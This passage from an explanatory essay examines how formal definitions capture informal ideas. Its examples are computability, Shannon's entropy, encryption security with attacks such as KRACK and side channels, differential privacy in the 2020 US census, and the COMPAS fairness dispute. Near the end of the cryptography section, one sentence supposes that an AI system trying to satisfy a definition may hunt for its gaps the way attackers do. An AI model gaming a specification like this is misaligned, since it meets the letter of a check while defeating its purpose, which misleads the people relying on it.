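Turing's definition of computability meets Carnap's requirements very well. It is exact, the machines are simple, and it has led to many theorems. Turing and Church started from different ideas, which can't both be what "calculable" meant all along. Both can still be good explications of it, because Carnap's similarity requirement is only that people can use the replacement in the same cases.

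Carnap also wanted it to be clear which objects a set of axioms is about. He noted that the usual axioms for the whole numbers also fit strange number systems with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. This causes some trouble for Church's definition, which is about functions of whole numbers, because one can ask which whole numbers he meant. A reasonable answer is to say beforehand, in ordinary words, what kind of calculation one has in mind.

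That first informal step matters, as an objection by the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár shows. Murawski (2004) describes it in *Church's thesis and its epistemological status*. If a machine halts, we can find this out by running it. If it never halts, perhaps somebody can prove that by some correct argument. So the Church–Turing thesis implies that some machine runs for ever although no correct argument of any kind could prove it. Kalmár found this so peculiar that he thought the notion of calculation should stay outside mathematics. But looking for a correct argument may take ingenuity, which an effective method must not require. Kalmár was in effect asking about a wider notion than the one Turing analysed, so his objection does not apply to Turing's.

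Shannon's entropy is exact and very fruitful, but whether it resembles information depends on how one has clarified the word. In everyday use, a false weather forecast is worse information than a true one, and entropy doesn't measure that difference. If we take "information" to mean only the number of signals an engineer needs to identify a message, the match is excellent. Shannon's proof that only entropy meets his three requirements is the nearest thing in his theory to a squeezing argument. But he had already set meaning aside on his first page, in ordinary English, before he defined anything. Much of a narrowing can happen in a sentence like that, which readers skip to get to the mathematics.

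When people disagree about whether a formal theory succeeded, they often have different kinds of success in mind. It may have done what the person who asked the question needed. It may have started a productive new science. Or it may have answered the whole of the informal question. These can come apart:

| Theory | Original purpose | New science | Whole informal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's computability | Yes: no method solves Hilbert's decision problem | Yes | No: it doesn't settle what a procedure is |
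| Shannon's information | Yes: engineers know the limits of a channel | Yes | No: it leaves out meaning |
| Carnap's inductive logic | No: logic alone doesn't fix the degree of support | In part: exact theories of confirmation | No |

Strawson's complaint is about the first column, though it looks like a complaint about the last. His puzzled person wanted to know where one argument went wrong, and a thermometer doesn't help with that. Strawson didn't require a theory of everything that "warm" can mean.

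The verdict in the first column also depends on who is asking. Turing's definition was enough for Hilbert, but it would not help a court decide whether one company had copied another's sorting algorithm.

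## Secure encryption from 1949: attacks outside the definition

Leaving something out of a definition of secure encryption is riskier than leaving meaning out of a theory of communication, because a codebreaker looks for whatever the code's designer overlooked. The noise on a telegraph line flips digits regardless of what anyone has proved about the code.

### Perfect secrecy

Shannon had worked on codes before he published his theory of communication. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) traces both the 1948 paper and its successor, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), to a classified report that Shannon wrote in 1945. The 1949 paper gave the first exact definition of secure encryption. An eavesdropper sees the encrypted text, or *ciphertext*, $C$ and wants to know the message $M$. The encryption has *perfect secrecy* if

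$$I(M;C) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $M$. An engineer wants this number to be as large as possible between the two ends of a telephone line. Here it has to be zero, which means that every message is exactly as probable after the eavesdropper has seen the ciphertext as it was before.

The *one-time pad* achieves this. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a single digit, 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". They tossed a fair coin beforehand and both know the result, which is their key. If the key is 0, Alice sends her digit unchanged, and if it is 1, she sends the opposite digit. Let $p$ be the probability that her message is 1:

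| Message | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $(1-p)/2$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $(1-p)/2$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $p/2$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $p/2$ |

The ciphertext is 1 in the second and third rows, with a total probability of $1/2$. Therefore

$$P(M=1 \mid C=1) = \frac{p/2}{1/2} = p,$$

and the same calculation works for $C=0$. If the eavesdropper was 90 per cent sure of a "yes" beforehand, she is still 90 per cent sure. The proof assumes nothing about her intelligence or her computers.

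For a longer message, Alice and Bob need a new coin toss for every digit, so the key is as long as the message. Any system with perfect secrecy needs a key this long. Every message that was possible before the eavesdropper saw the ciphertext must still be possible afterwards, so some key must turn each message into that ciphertext. Two messages can't share a key, because Bob wouldn't know which one Alice meant. So there must be at least as many keys as messages, and if there are $2^n$ messages, a key needs at least $n$ digits. With eight possible messages and only four keys, an eavesdropper could try all four keys and rule out at least half the messages.

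Alice and Bob can't reuse the key either. If they encrypt two messages with the same coin tosses, an eavesdropper can compare the ciphertexts digit by digit. The ciphertexts differ exactly where the messages differ, whatever the key was, and if the messages are in English, that is often enough to work out both.

Even perfect secrecy covers only part of what people want from encryption. Someone who intercepts Alice's digit and flips it turns her "yes" into a "no" without learning what she said.

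### Semantic security

A shop and a customer who have never met can't toss coins together beforehand. *Public-key encryption*, which Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, doesn't require them to. Bob publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to him, and keeps a second key secret, which he uses to decrypt them. But this method can't have perfect secrecy, because an eavesdropper with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message with the public key until one matched the encrypted message she had intercepted.

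Goldwasser and Micali, two computer scientists at Berkeley, proposed a weaker standard. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), they wanted a scheme in which someone who has the ciphertext and knows the encryption method can't obtain any information about the message. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), they made clear that this applies to an attacker with "polynomially bounded" resources, which is the definition of efficient computation that Cobham and Edmonds had introduced. Under this standard, now known as *semantic security*, whatever such an attacker can work out about the message with the ciphertext, she could, roughly speaking, have worked out almost as well without it.

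Goldreich (2006) uses two weaker definitions in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* to show why the words "any information" matter. The first requires only that nobody can find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets this definition. The second requires only that nobody can recover the whole message, and a scheme that encrypts just the second half can meet it.

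Cryptographers usually state semantic security as a game, which they have proved equivalent to the wording above:

1. A referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

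Anyone can win half the time by guessing. The scheme is secure if no attacker who runs in polynomial time can do noticeably better, so that

$$\left|P(\text{correct guess}) - \tfrac12\right|$$

is *negligible*. This means that as the key length $n$ grows, the difference eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every $k$. The definition has to allow some difference, because an attacker might guess the secret key by luck.

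The attacker wins this game against any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because she can encrypt both messages herself and see which one matches the ciphertext she was given. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random. In a toy version of their scheme, Bob picks two secret primes, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, together with the number 6. To send a 0, Alice squares a random number and sends the remainder on division by 77. To send a 1, she multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. If her random number is 2, she sends 4 for a 0 and 24 for a 1. If it is 3, she sends 9 for a 0 and 54 for a 1.

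Bob divides what he receives by 7. A square leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 (unless it is a multiple of 7, which Alice avoids), and six times a square leaves 3, 5 or 6. So 4 and 9 mean 0, while 24 and 54 mean 1. Anyone can factor 77, but if the primes have hundreds of digits, there is no published method for quickly telling the two kinds of number apart on an ordinary computer without knowing the primes.

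The security proof for a single digit is that an attacker who wins the game can tell squares from six times squares, so if that task is hard, nobody can win. Cryptographers call such an argument a *reduction*.

The new definition allowed short keys that people could reuse, even with strangers. The original scheme was wasteful because it turned each binary digit of a message into 1,024 when the modulus was 1,024 digits long. But Blum and Goldwasser's *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information* soon presented a scheme that compared well with RSA, the best-known public-key system, in both speed and the length of the encrypted message.

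In return, the guarantee came to depend on an unproved assumption that a certain mathematical task is hard. In the game, the attacker sees only a public key and a ciphertext, but a real attacker may be able to see other things too.

### Time, power and error messages

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a device takes to use it. A few years later he and his colleagues did the same by measuring the power a device draws. These attacks use a *side channel*, a source of information other than the messages themselves.

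Side channels lie outside the game because the game treats encryption as a function. Two programs that compute the same function can take different amounts of time, as bubble sort and merge sort do. If a program does extra work for each 1 in a secret key, its running time depends on the key. So a scheme can be semantically secure while a device that runs it leaks the key.

The mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes (2019) write in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that side channels had mattered in practice since at least the 1940s, but that nobody seriously tried to model them until the 2000s. Side channels are also awkward to block. Engineers can add dummy steps so that a 0 in the key takes as much time and power as a 1. But those steps may help an attacker who can make the device malfunction, because an error changes the result only if it occurs in a real step.

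Several attacks on SSL, the protocol that protects web pages and was later called TLS, fell outside the definition of security. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that one of the protocol's methods of encrypting and authenticating messages was secure, and he assured users that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding that a sender adds to bring a message up to a standard length. In 2003 other researchers presented an attack based on how a receiver rejects altered messages. The receiver could react differently to bad padding than to a bad authentication code, and the difference revealed information about the message.

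A revised version in 2006 removed most of the difference in timing, and its designers thought the rest was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved that this version met a new definition, but warned that the proof assumed that receivers reveal nothing about why they reject a message. Two years later Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson published an attack that used the remaining difference in timing. They wrote, correctly, that it did not contradict the 2011 theorem, but the theorem did not protect users against it.

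### The Wi-Fi proof and KRACK

When a laptop joins a password-protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router. This *four-way handshake* confirms that both know the password and gives them a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) uses a logic designed for reasoning about protocols to prove, among other things, that the handshake in the WPA2 standard keeps the key secret from an attacker who tampers with the messages.

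In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, announced the key reinstallation attack (KRACK) on WPA2. It let someone within radio range read traffic that a laptop had encrypted. Vanhoef found the weakness while rereading some code, when he noticed the instruction that puts the key into use and wondered what would happen if the program ran it twice.

Wi-Fi encryption resembles a one-time pad. The laptop uses the short key to generate a long string of random-looking digits and combines them with the message. A counter goes up by one with each packet of data so that every packet gets a different string. When the laptop installs the key (puts it into use), it sets the counter to zero. But radio messages sometimes get lost, so a router that doesn't receive the laptop's final reply sends its previous message again. The laptop then installs the same key again, which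 resets the counter to zero. It encrypts the next packets with strings it has already used, with the same result as reusing a one-time pad.

KRACK did not contradict the proof. The attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate either side in the handshake, so the properties He and colleagues had proved still held. Their model didn't cover when a device installs the key. Other sound proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as the counter never repeats a value. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concluded that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately and that apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. Green partly blamed the standard, which was hard for outside researchers to obtain and described the handshake only in scattered fragments of pseudocode.

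A later analysis was more specific. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 proof, each of which was enough on its own to hide the attack:

- The proof didn't consider the properties of the encryption that uses the key.
- It left out all the counters except one, for the key that a whole network shares, and assumed that this one only ever goes up. Devices that followed the standard could violate that assumption.
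- It treated the handshake as a straight line of steps, without the repetitions and returns to earlier steps that the standard allows.

The assumption about the counter is arguably an error, since it was false of devices that complied with the standard. The rest is narrowing.

The first informal repairs failed. The standards body adopted a fix, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both it and one of their own earlier suggestions. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included key installation, counters, retransmitted messages and even a power-saving mode that seems irrelevant to security. They also made the worst-case assumption that an attacker learns the key as soon as a device repeats a counter value. Their automated prover found KRACK in the unpatched protocol. After adding two patches, one of which forbids resetting the counter of a key already in use, they proved that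 the keys stay secret. Most of the proofs ran without human help in about two hours.

This is good evidence that people can repair a definition after a failure. The wider model still leaves out side channels and mistakes in particular products. One such mistake, Kr00k, caused some Wi-Fi chips to keep sending data after a device had disconnected. This was a problem for people who owned the chips, even though it was not evidence against the new proof.

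### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes were criticizing such proofs long before KRACK. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. In their 2019 survey, they called "provable security" an oxymoron and said they preferred the word "argument" to "proof", because people expect to be able to question an argument, while a "proof" sounds like something to accept without reading.

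One example is Bluetooth, the short-range radio system in headphones and phones. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that one method of pairing two devices is secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the method. During pairing, each device sends the other a point on a curve, and the owner compares six-digit numbers on the two screens to check that nobody has tampered with the points. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object, but real devices calculated the six digits from only one of its two coordinates. The check could therefore miss a change to the other coordinate.

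Goldreich, replying to an early version of the 2007 article, called its claims "utterly wrong" and compared the critique to postmodernism. He also made two serious points. The first was that when a scheme with a proof fails, people blame the proof, although the fault usually lies in the definition. The second was that attackers do what the designer didn't expect, so a designer's intuition is a worse guide in cryptography than in most sciences, and rigour matters more. He disliked the phrase "provable security" because he thought "provable" added nothing to a claim that a scientist is entitled to make.

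Goldreich's diagnosis fits Wi-Fi and TLS well, because the problem in both was what the researchers had modelled. But he also wrote that the choice of a discipline's basic models rests on intuition. Rigorous proof starts only after someone has decided what an attacker can see and do, and in the cases above the error was in that decision. So his defence of the proofs seems right, as does Koblitz and Menezes's warning that a proof can give users false confidence.

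A definition can also become inadequate when people find new uses for the thing it defines. The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984 and requires that nobody can forge another person's signature. It doesn't prevent someone from creating a new key that makes another person's signature pass as his own. This hardly mattered with signatures on paper, because few people want to claim a letter that someone else signed. It could matter a lot in an online lottery where the winner proves her claim by showing that her key fits the signature on the winning number. In 2015 researchers found a weakness of this type in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The designers fixed it before anyone used the protocol.

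Schemes can also fail inside the definition, when a hardness assumption turns out to be false. Koblitz and Menezes list several cases, including an encryption scheme whose designers expected an attack to be infeasible. Other researchers recovered its secret key in five minutes for one proposed setting and thirty for another. These assumptions were new and little studied, but older ones also carry some risk. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, which would break both RSA and Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. In December 2026 the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate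 threat to the public.

Some theorists have responded to side channels by widening the definition. In *leakage resilience*, a scheme must stay secure even if the attacker also learns a limited amount about the secret key, perhaps half of its digits. Koblitz and Menezes think this is hopeless as a general solution. How much a device leaks depends on how its manufacturer built it and how close the attacker can get, so nobody can promise that the leak stays within the limit. The schemes also tend to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit. Koblitz and Menezes recommend choosing practical countermeasures case by case.

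That seems too pessimistic about widening in general, given the Wi-Fi result. The steps missing from the Wi-Fi proof were in the written standard, where a careful reader could find them, but no document lists everything a chip gives off while it works. A leakage theorem can still be useful to an engineer who has some reason, independent of the theorem, to believe the limit it assumes.

Koblitz and Menezes don't want to abandon proofs. They agree with the cryptographer Jonathan Katz that it would be "snobbery at its purest" to reject them for falling short of pure mathematics. A proof rules out whole classes of attack, which lets testers concentrate on the others, and a step that is hard to prove may point to a real weakness. They also repeat an observation by Brian Snow, formerly of the US National Security Agency, that proofs help attackers by showing them which methods aren't worth trying.

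Snow's observation explains why an omission that looks harmless can be dangerous here. Interference sometimes destroys the last message of a Wi-Fi handshake, so laptops were probably reinstalling keys by accident for years before 2017. The proof may have covered nearly every case that came up in ordinary use, but an attacker can cause the rare exception whenever she likes. A proof that rules out other attacks also gives her more reason to look for it. The same reasoning applies to anything that searches hard enough for gaps in a definition, possibly including an AI system trying to satisfy one.

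## Privacy and fairness from 1977: an impossible question and rival definitions

Encrypting a message is in one respect easier than publishing statistics, because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A census office publishes its tables for everybody, so someone who wants to find out a neighbour's race or age reads the same figures as a demographer.

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a privacy standard, usually stated as the rule that a database should reveal nothing about anyone that a reader couldn't have learned without it. Goldwasser and Micali's semantic security, which came five years later, sets much the same requirement for an encrypted message. Dalenius himself defined "disclosure", in a passage quoted in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017). A disclosure takes place if published statistics let someone determine a fact about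 a person more accurately than they could have without the statistics. He wrote that eliminating disclosures was "not operationally feasible" and would unreasonably restrict which statistics anyone could release.

### Why no useful database can meet the aim

In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that Dalenius was right to doubt it. In her example, Terry Gross regards her exact height as very private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact is nearly useless to someone who doesn't know the average, but anyone who has both the fact and the database can work out her height, whether or not she is in the database.

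The general proof, which Dwork worked out with Moni Naor, uses what people learn from the database as the key to a one-time pad. Readers of a useful database must learn something they couldn't have predicted, such as whether a new drug works. In a simple case, the result is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't, and outsiders think the two equally likely. A secret about Gross is likewise 1 if she has diabetes and 0 if she doesn't. Somebody who knows both digits writes a note that states only whether they match. The note alone reveals nothing about her, because a match was equally likely whether or not she has diabetes, but anyone who also reads the database can work out the secret. Noise in the published answers doesn't prevent this, since the full proof uses a technique for extracting the same key from two slightly different copies of the answers.

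Such a note is contrived, because its writer must already know the secret, but ordinary knowledge can have the same effect. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that a man smokes learns something about his health, even if the man has never heard of the study. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, call this kind of side information the key obstacle to Dalenius's aim.

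Encryption avoids the problem because a ciphertext is supposed to be useless to the eavesdropper. A database would also be private if it were useless. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) describes Dalenius's aim as a demand to release information without releasing information.

### Differential privacy

Dwork therefore changed the question. She stopped asking what a reader can learn about Gross and asked how much difference it makes whether Gross's data are in the database. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two databases that differ in one person's data, and let $M$ be a procedure that publishes results with some randomness in them. $M$ is *$\varepsilon$-differentially private* if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

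$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot \Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The two databases can swap places, so the limit works in both directions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.105. If an insurer who consults the results has a 10 per cent chance of refusing Gross cover when her data are absent, the chance is at most 11.05 per cent when they are present.

The randomness is essential. Suppose a procedure without randomness gives different results for two databases. If we change one database into the other one person at a time, at some point a single person's data must change the result. The probability of the new result then goes from 0 to 1, which no finite $\varepsilon$ allows.

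The simplest method is older than the definition. In 1965 the statistician S. L. Warner introduced *randomized response* for surveys with embarrassing questions. In a common version, each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac34$:

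| True answer | Chance of saying "yes" | Chance of saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In either column, one probability is three times the other, so $e^\varepsilon = 3$ and $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If we thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance that someone had taken drugs, and they say "yes", the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.75\times 0.1}{0.75\times 0.1 + 0.25\times 0.9} = 25\%.$$

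So a "yes" gives some information, but the person can always attribute it to the coin. The survey can still estimate the share $q$ of people who have taken drugs, because the expected share of "yes" answers is $\tfrac34 q + \tfrac14(1-q) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac{q}{2}$. When 350 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the best estimate of $q$ is 20 per cent. The coins typically make this estimate wrong by about 3 percentage points, or 30 people.

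If people trust the organization collecting the data, they can answer truthfully and the organization can add noise to the total. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a difference that small. For the same $\varepsilon$, the published count would typically be off by about one person, however many people took part.

Each further question weakens the privacy guarantee. Two results with $\varepsilon = 1$ each have a combined guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$, which is why people call the total a *privacy budget*. The guarantee is also weaker for groups, with a factor of $e^{c\varepsilon}$ for $c$ people together. Dwork accepted this because the purpose of a database is to reveal facts about large groups.

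### What the definition leaves out

Dwork wrote that "a bad disclosure can still occur". For example, the smoker's insurer can still draw its conclusion. She promised Gross only that the presence of Gross's data wouldn't cause such a disclosure, and that Gross couldn't have prevented it by withholding the data.

From 2011 several researchers objected that this guarantee misses much of what people expect from privacy. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that it is reliable only if people's data are independent of each other, which they often aren't. For example, the five members of a household might always catch the same infections. With $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, changing one person's record changes the probability of any published case count by at most a factor of 3, but changing all five records can change it by up to a factor of $3^5 = 243$. An observer who knows that the members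 fall ill together can therefore learn much more about each of them than a factor of 3 would allow.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of the definition, replied that preventing inferences of this kind would also prevent science. He suggested that people may be entitled to privacy for data they own, though not for all data about them. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* convincingly explains the disagreement. The definition limits the *effect* of a person's data on the results without any assumption about independence, while limiting what an observer can *learn* about the person requires such an assumption. Both sides were right about their own version of privacy, but only the limit on effect is compatible with publishing useful statistics about things the observer already partly knows.

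Differential privacy also omits the social rules about who may tell what to whom. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting. A patient who tells her doctor about a miscarriage has lost no privacy, but she loses some if the doctor tells her employer. Differential privacy does not distinguish between these listeners, and a company could publish statistics that satisfy it using data the company should not have collected. Dwork credits conversations with Nissenbaum for her interest in the subject, so she presumably knew about these rules when she left them out.

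Finally, the definition doesn't settle $\varepsilon$, so someone has to choose its value. The US Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) describes the possible values as a range from perfect privacy and low accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0$ to perfect accuracy and low privacy at $\varepsilon = \infty$. At the bureau, a committee chose the value.

### The 2020 census

American law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that lets a reader identify the data a particular person supplied. For several decades the Bureau protected people partly by *swapping*, exchanging some records between places. Its researchers then tried to reconstruct individual records from its 2010 tables. They reported that an attacker with a good outside list of names could identify 179 million people, about 58 per cent of the population.

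Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, each giving people different identities. The objection is strong where it holds, but it doesn't hold for every census block. In 2023 John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and his colleagues reported that an attacker could use the published tables alone to verify a perfect reconstruction in 70 per cent of blocks, which contained 97 million people.

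For the 2020 census the Bureau switched to differential privacy, and it raised the privacy-loss budget twice in the months before it published the results. Its first four test releases used 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for data on housing. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) announced an increase to 10.3 and 1.9, a total of 12.2. In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) announced final values of 17.14 and 2.47, a total of $\varepsilon = 19.61$, for the data that states use to draw electoral districts.

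The guarantee is stronger than this figure suggests. Taken literally, the figure allows the presence of one person's data to make a result $e^{19.61}$, or about 330 million, times as likely, which would be hardly any protection. But the Bureau proved its guarantee for a variant of differential privacy, and converting it to the ordinary kind loses a lot. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) works out what the original guarantee means for an attacker trying to tell two neighbouring databases apart. If she accepts a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases, the guarantee is as good as ordinary differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 4.25$, and she can detect a real difference at most 70 per cent of the time. If she accepts 5 per cent, the equivalent is 2.94, and she can succeed up to about 95 per cent of the time. Real attackers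 may do much worse, but the guarantee alone would not reassure somebody with a strong reason to hide an answer.

Other people thought the Bureau was adding too much noise. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) recounts that Alabama went to court to block the new method. The most detailed evidence came from *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), in which Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the published 2010 figures with versions the Bureau had run through its new system, and generated thousands of realistic district maps from each. With a budget of 12.2, the average voting precinct gained or lost 18 people, about 1 per cent of its population, and with a budget of 4.5 it gained or lost 33. The errors weren't purely random, because after adding noise the Bureau adjusted the counts so that none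 was negative and the totals agreed. Replacing negative counts with zeros pushes small counts up on average, and other counts must fall if the total is fixed. Kenny and colleagues found that the system moved people between places in ways that understated racial and political diversity, and sometimes changed the number of districts in which minorities form a majority.

They also found that map drawers could no longer comply with the "one person, one vote" rule as courts apply it. Most states draw congressional districts with populations equal to within one person. Maps whose districts looked equal in the protected data often had differences several times larger in the original data.

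*Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021) was more reassuring. Using reconstructed Texas data and an earlier version of the system, it found that map drawers could still produce districts with tolerable population balance and detect racially polarized voting. The two research groups partly disagree about how much precision is necessary. The Supreme Court has required states to justify population differences between districts even when they are smaller than the census's own expected error, so equality to within one person was already something of a legal fiction. The evidence of racial and political bias is more worrying, because bias can affect who wins elections.

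The Bureau replied by raising the privacy budget from 12.2 to 19.61 and using most of the increase to make population and race counts more accurate for areas larger than a block. It also changed the adjustments that had caused bias. In July 2021 it released *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*, which listed error rates for tribal areas, small towns and rural counties so that users could check the data's accuracy. The Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect data on individual blocks because, it said, providing such data would make protection impossible. It also published its code, which is partly why critics could measure the new noise so precisely. It could never do the same with swapping, because an attacker who knew the details could undo the swaps.

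On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that binds the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in all its statistical products. The preferred method is now *coarsening*, such as rounding or merging categories, and the Bureau may withhold figures as a last resort. The order rules out differential privacy, which requires randomness, as well as swapping. A department spokesperson told NPR for *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but didn't respond when asked for examples.

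Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that the order will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. One of her examples is a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing each firm's number of employees would be illegal, so the Bureau merges them into totals. Suppose it publishes these:

- 17 employees at the two firms in North Bend, and 28 at the two in South Bend
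- 32 at the two breweries, and 13 at the two bottlers
- 20 at the two publicly owned firms, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler

Every figure covers two firms, but a reader can still work out how many employees each firm has. The two North Bend firms have 4 more employees than the two bottlers. The North Bend bottler is in both totals, so the North Bend brewery must have 4 more than the South Bend bottler. Together those two have 20, so the brewery has 12 and the bottler has 8, and subtraction gives the other two firms. Coarsening can protect people if it is drastic enough, but someone must check every combination of tables for leaks like this one.

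The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the order doesn't affect data already published, and promises test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Abowd told NPR that the data would be drastically less detailed, and that most political mapmakers would probably find the redistricting data unusable. A later administration could revoke the order before 2030.

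### The COMPAS dispute

Differential privacy gave people who disagreed about the census one definition to argue over. A dispute about a criminal risk score produced several.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters compared the scores of several thousand defendants with their records over the next two years, and counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend:

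| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, argued from the last row that a flag meant roughly the same for both groups, so a judge had no reason to read it differently for a black defendant.

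Both were right about the figures. Within months two papers showed that the conflict was not peculiar to COMPAS. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* contains the simpler argument. Take a group of $N$ people of whom a share $p$, the *base rate*, reoffend. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, so it correctly flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ people. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so for each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend:

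$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, two groups of 1,000 people come out like this:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
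| Others flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 233/500 = 0.467 | 140/700 = 0.200 |

We could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 0.2 and keep the false negative rate at 0.3. Then 78 per cent of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in the second, and Northpointe's complaint would be justified.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They start from *calibration*, which requires that of the people in each group with a score of, say, 60 per cent, 60 per cent reoffend. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate. Let $x$ be the average score of those who don't reoffend and $y$ the average score of those who do. Then

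$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

Fairness in ProPublica's sense requires both groups to have the same $x$ and $y$. If their base rates differ, that is possible only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which means the tool predicts everyone's future perfectly.

These theorems don't settle which measure matters. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that only calibration matters, using an example about coin tosses. Suppose everybody in one room has a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while in a second room half the people have 90 per cent coins and half have 10 per cent coins. A forecaster who knows each coin's bias predicts heads whenever heads is more likely than not. She predicts heads for everybody in the first room, so her false positive rate there is 100 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the second. She has treated nobody unfairly,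 and nobody could forecast better, so unequal error rates alone can't prove that a tool is unfair.

That seems right about coins. But a defendant's chance of a new charge depends on how many police patrol his street, whether he has a job, and other things that may themselves be unfair.

### Institutions and history

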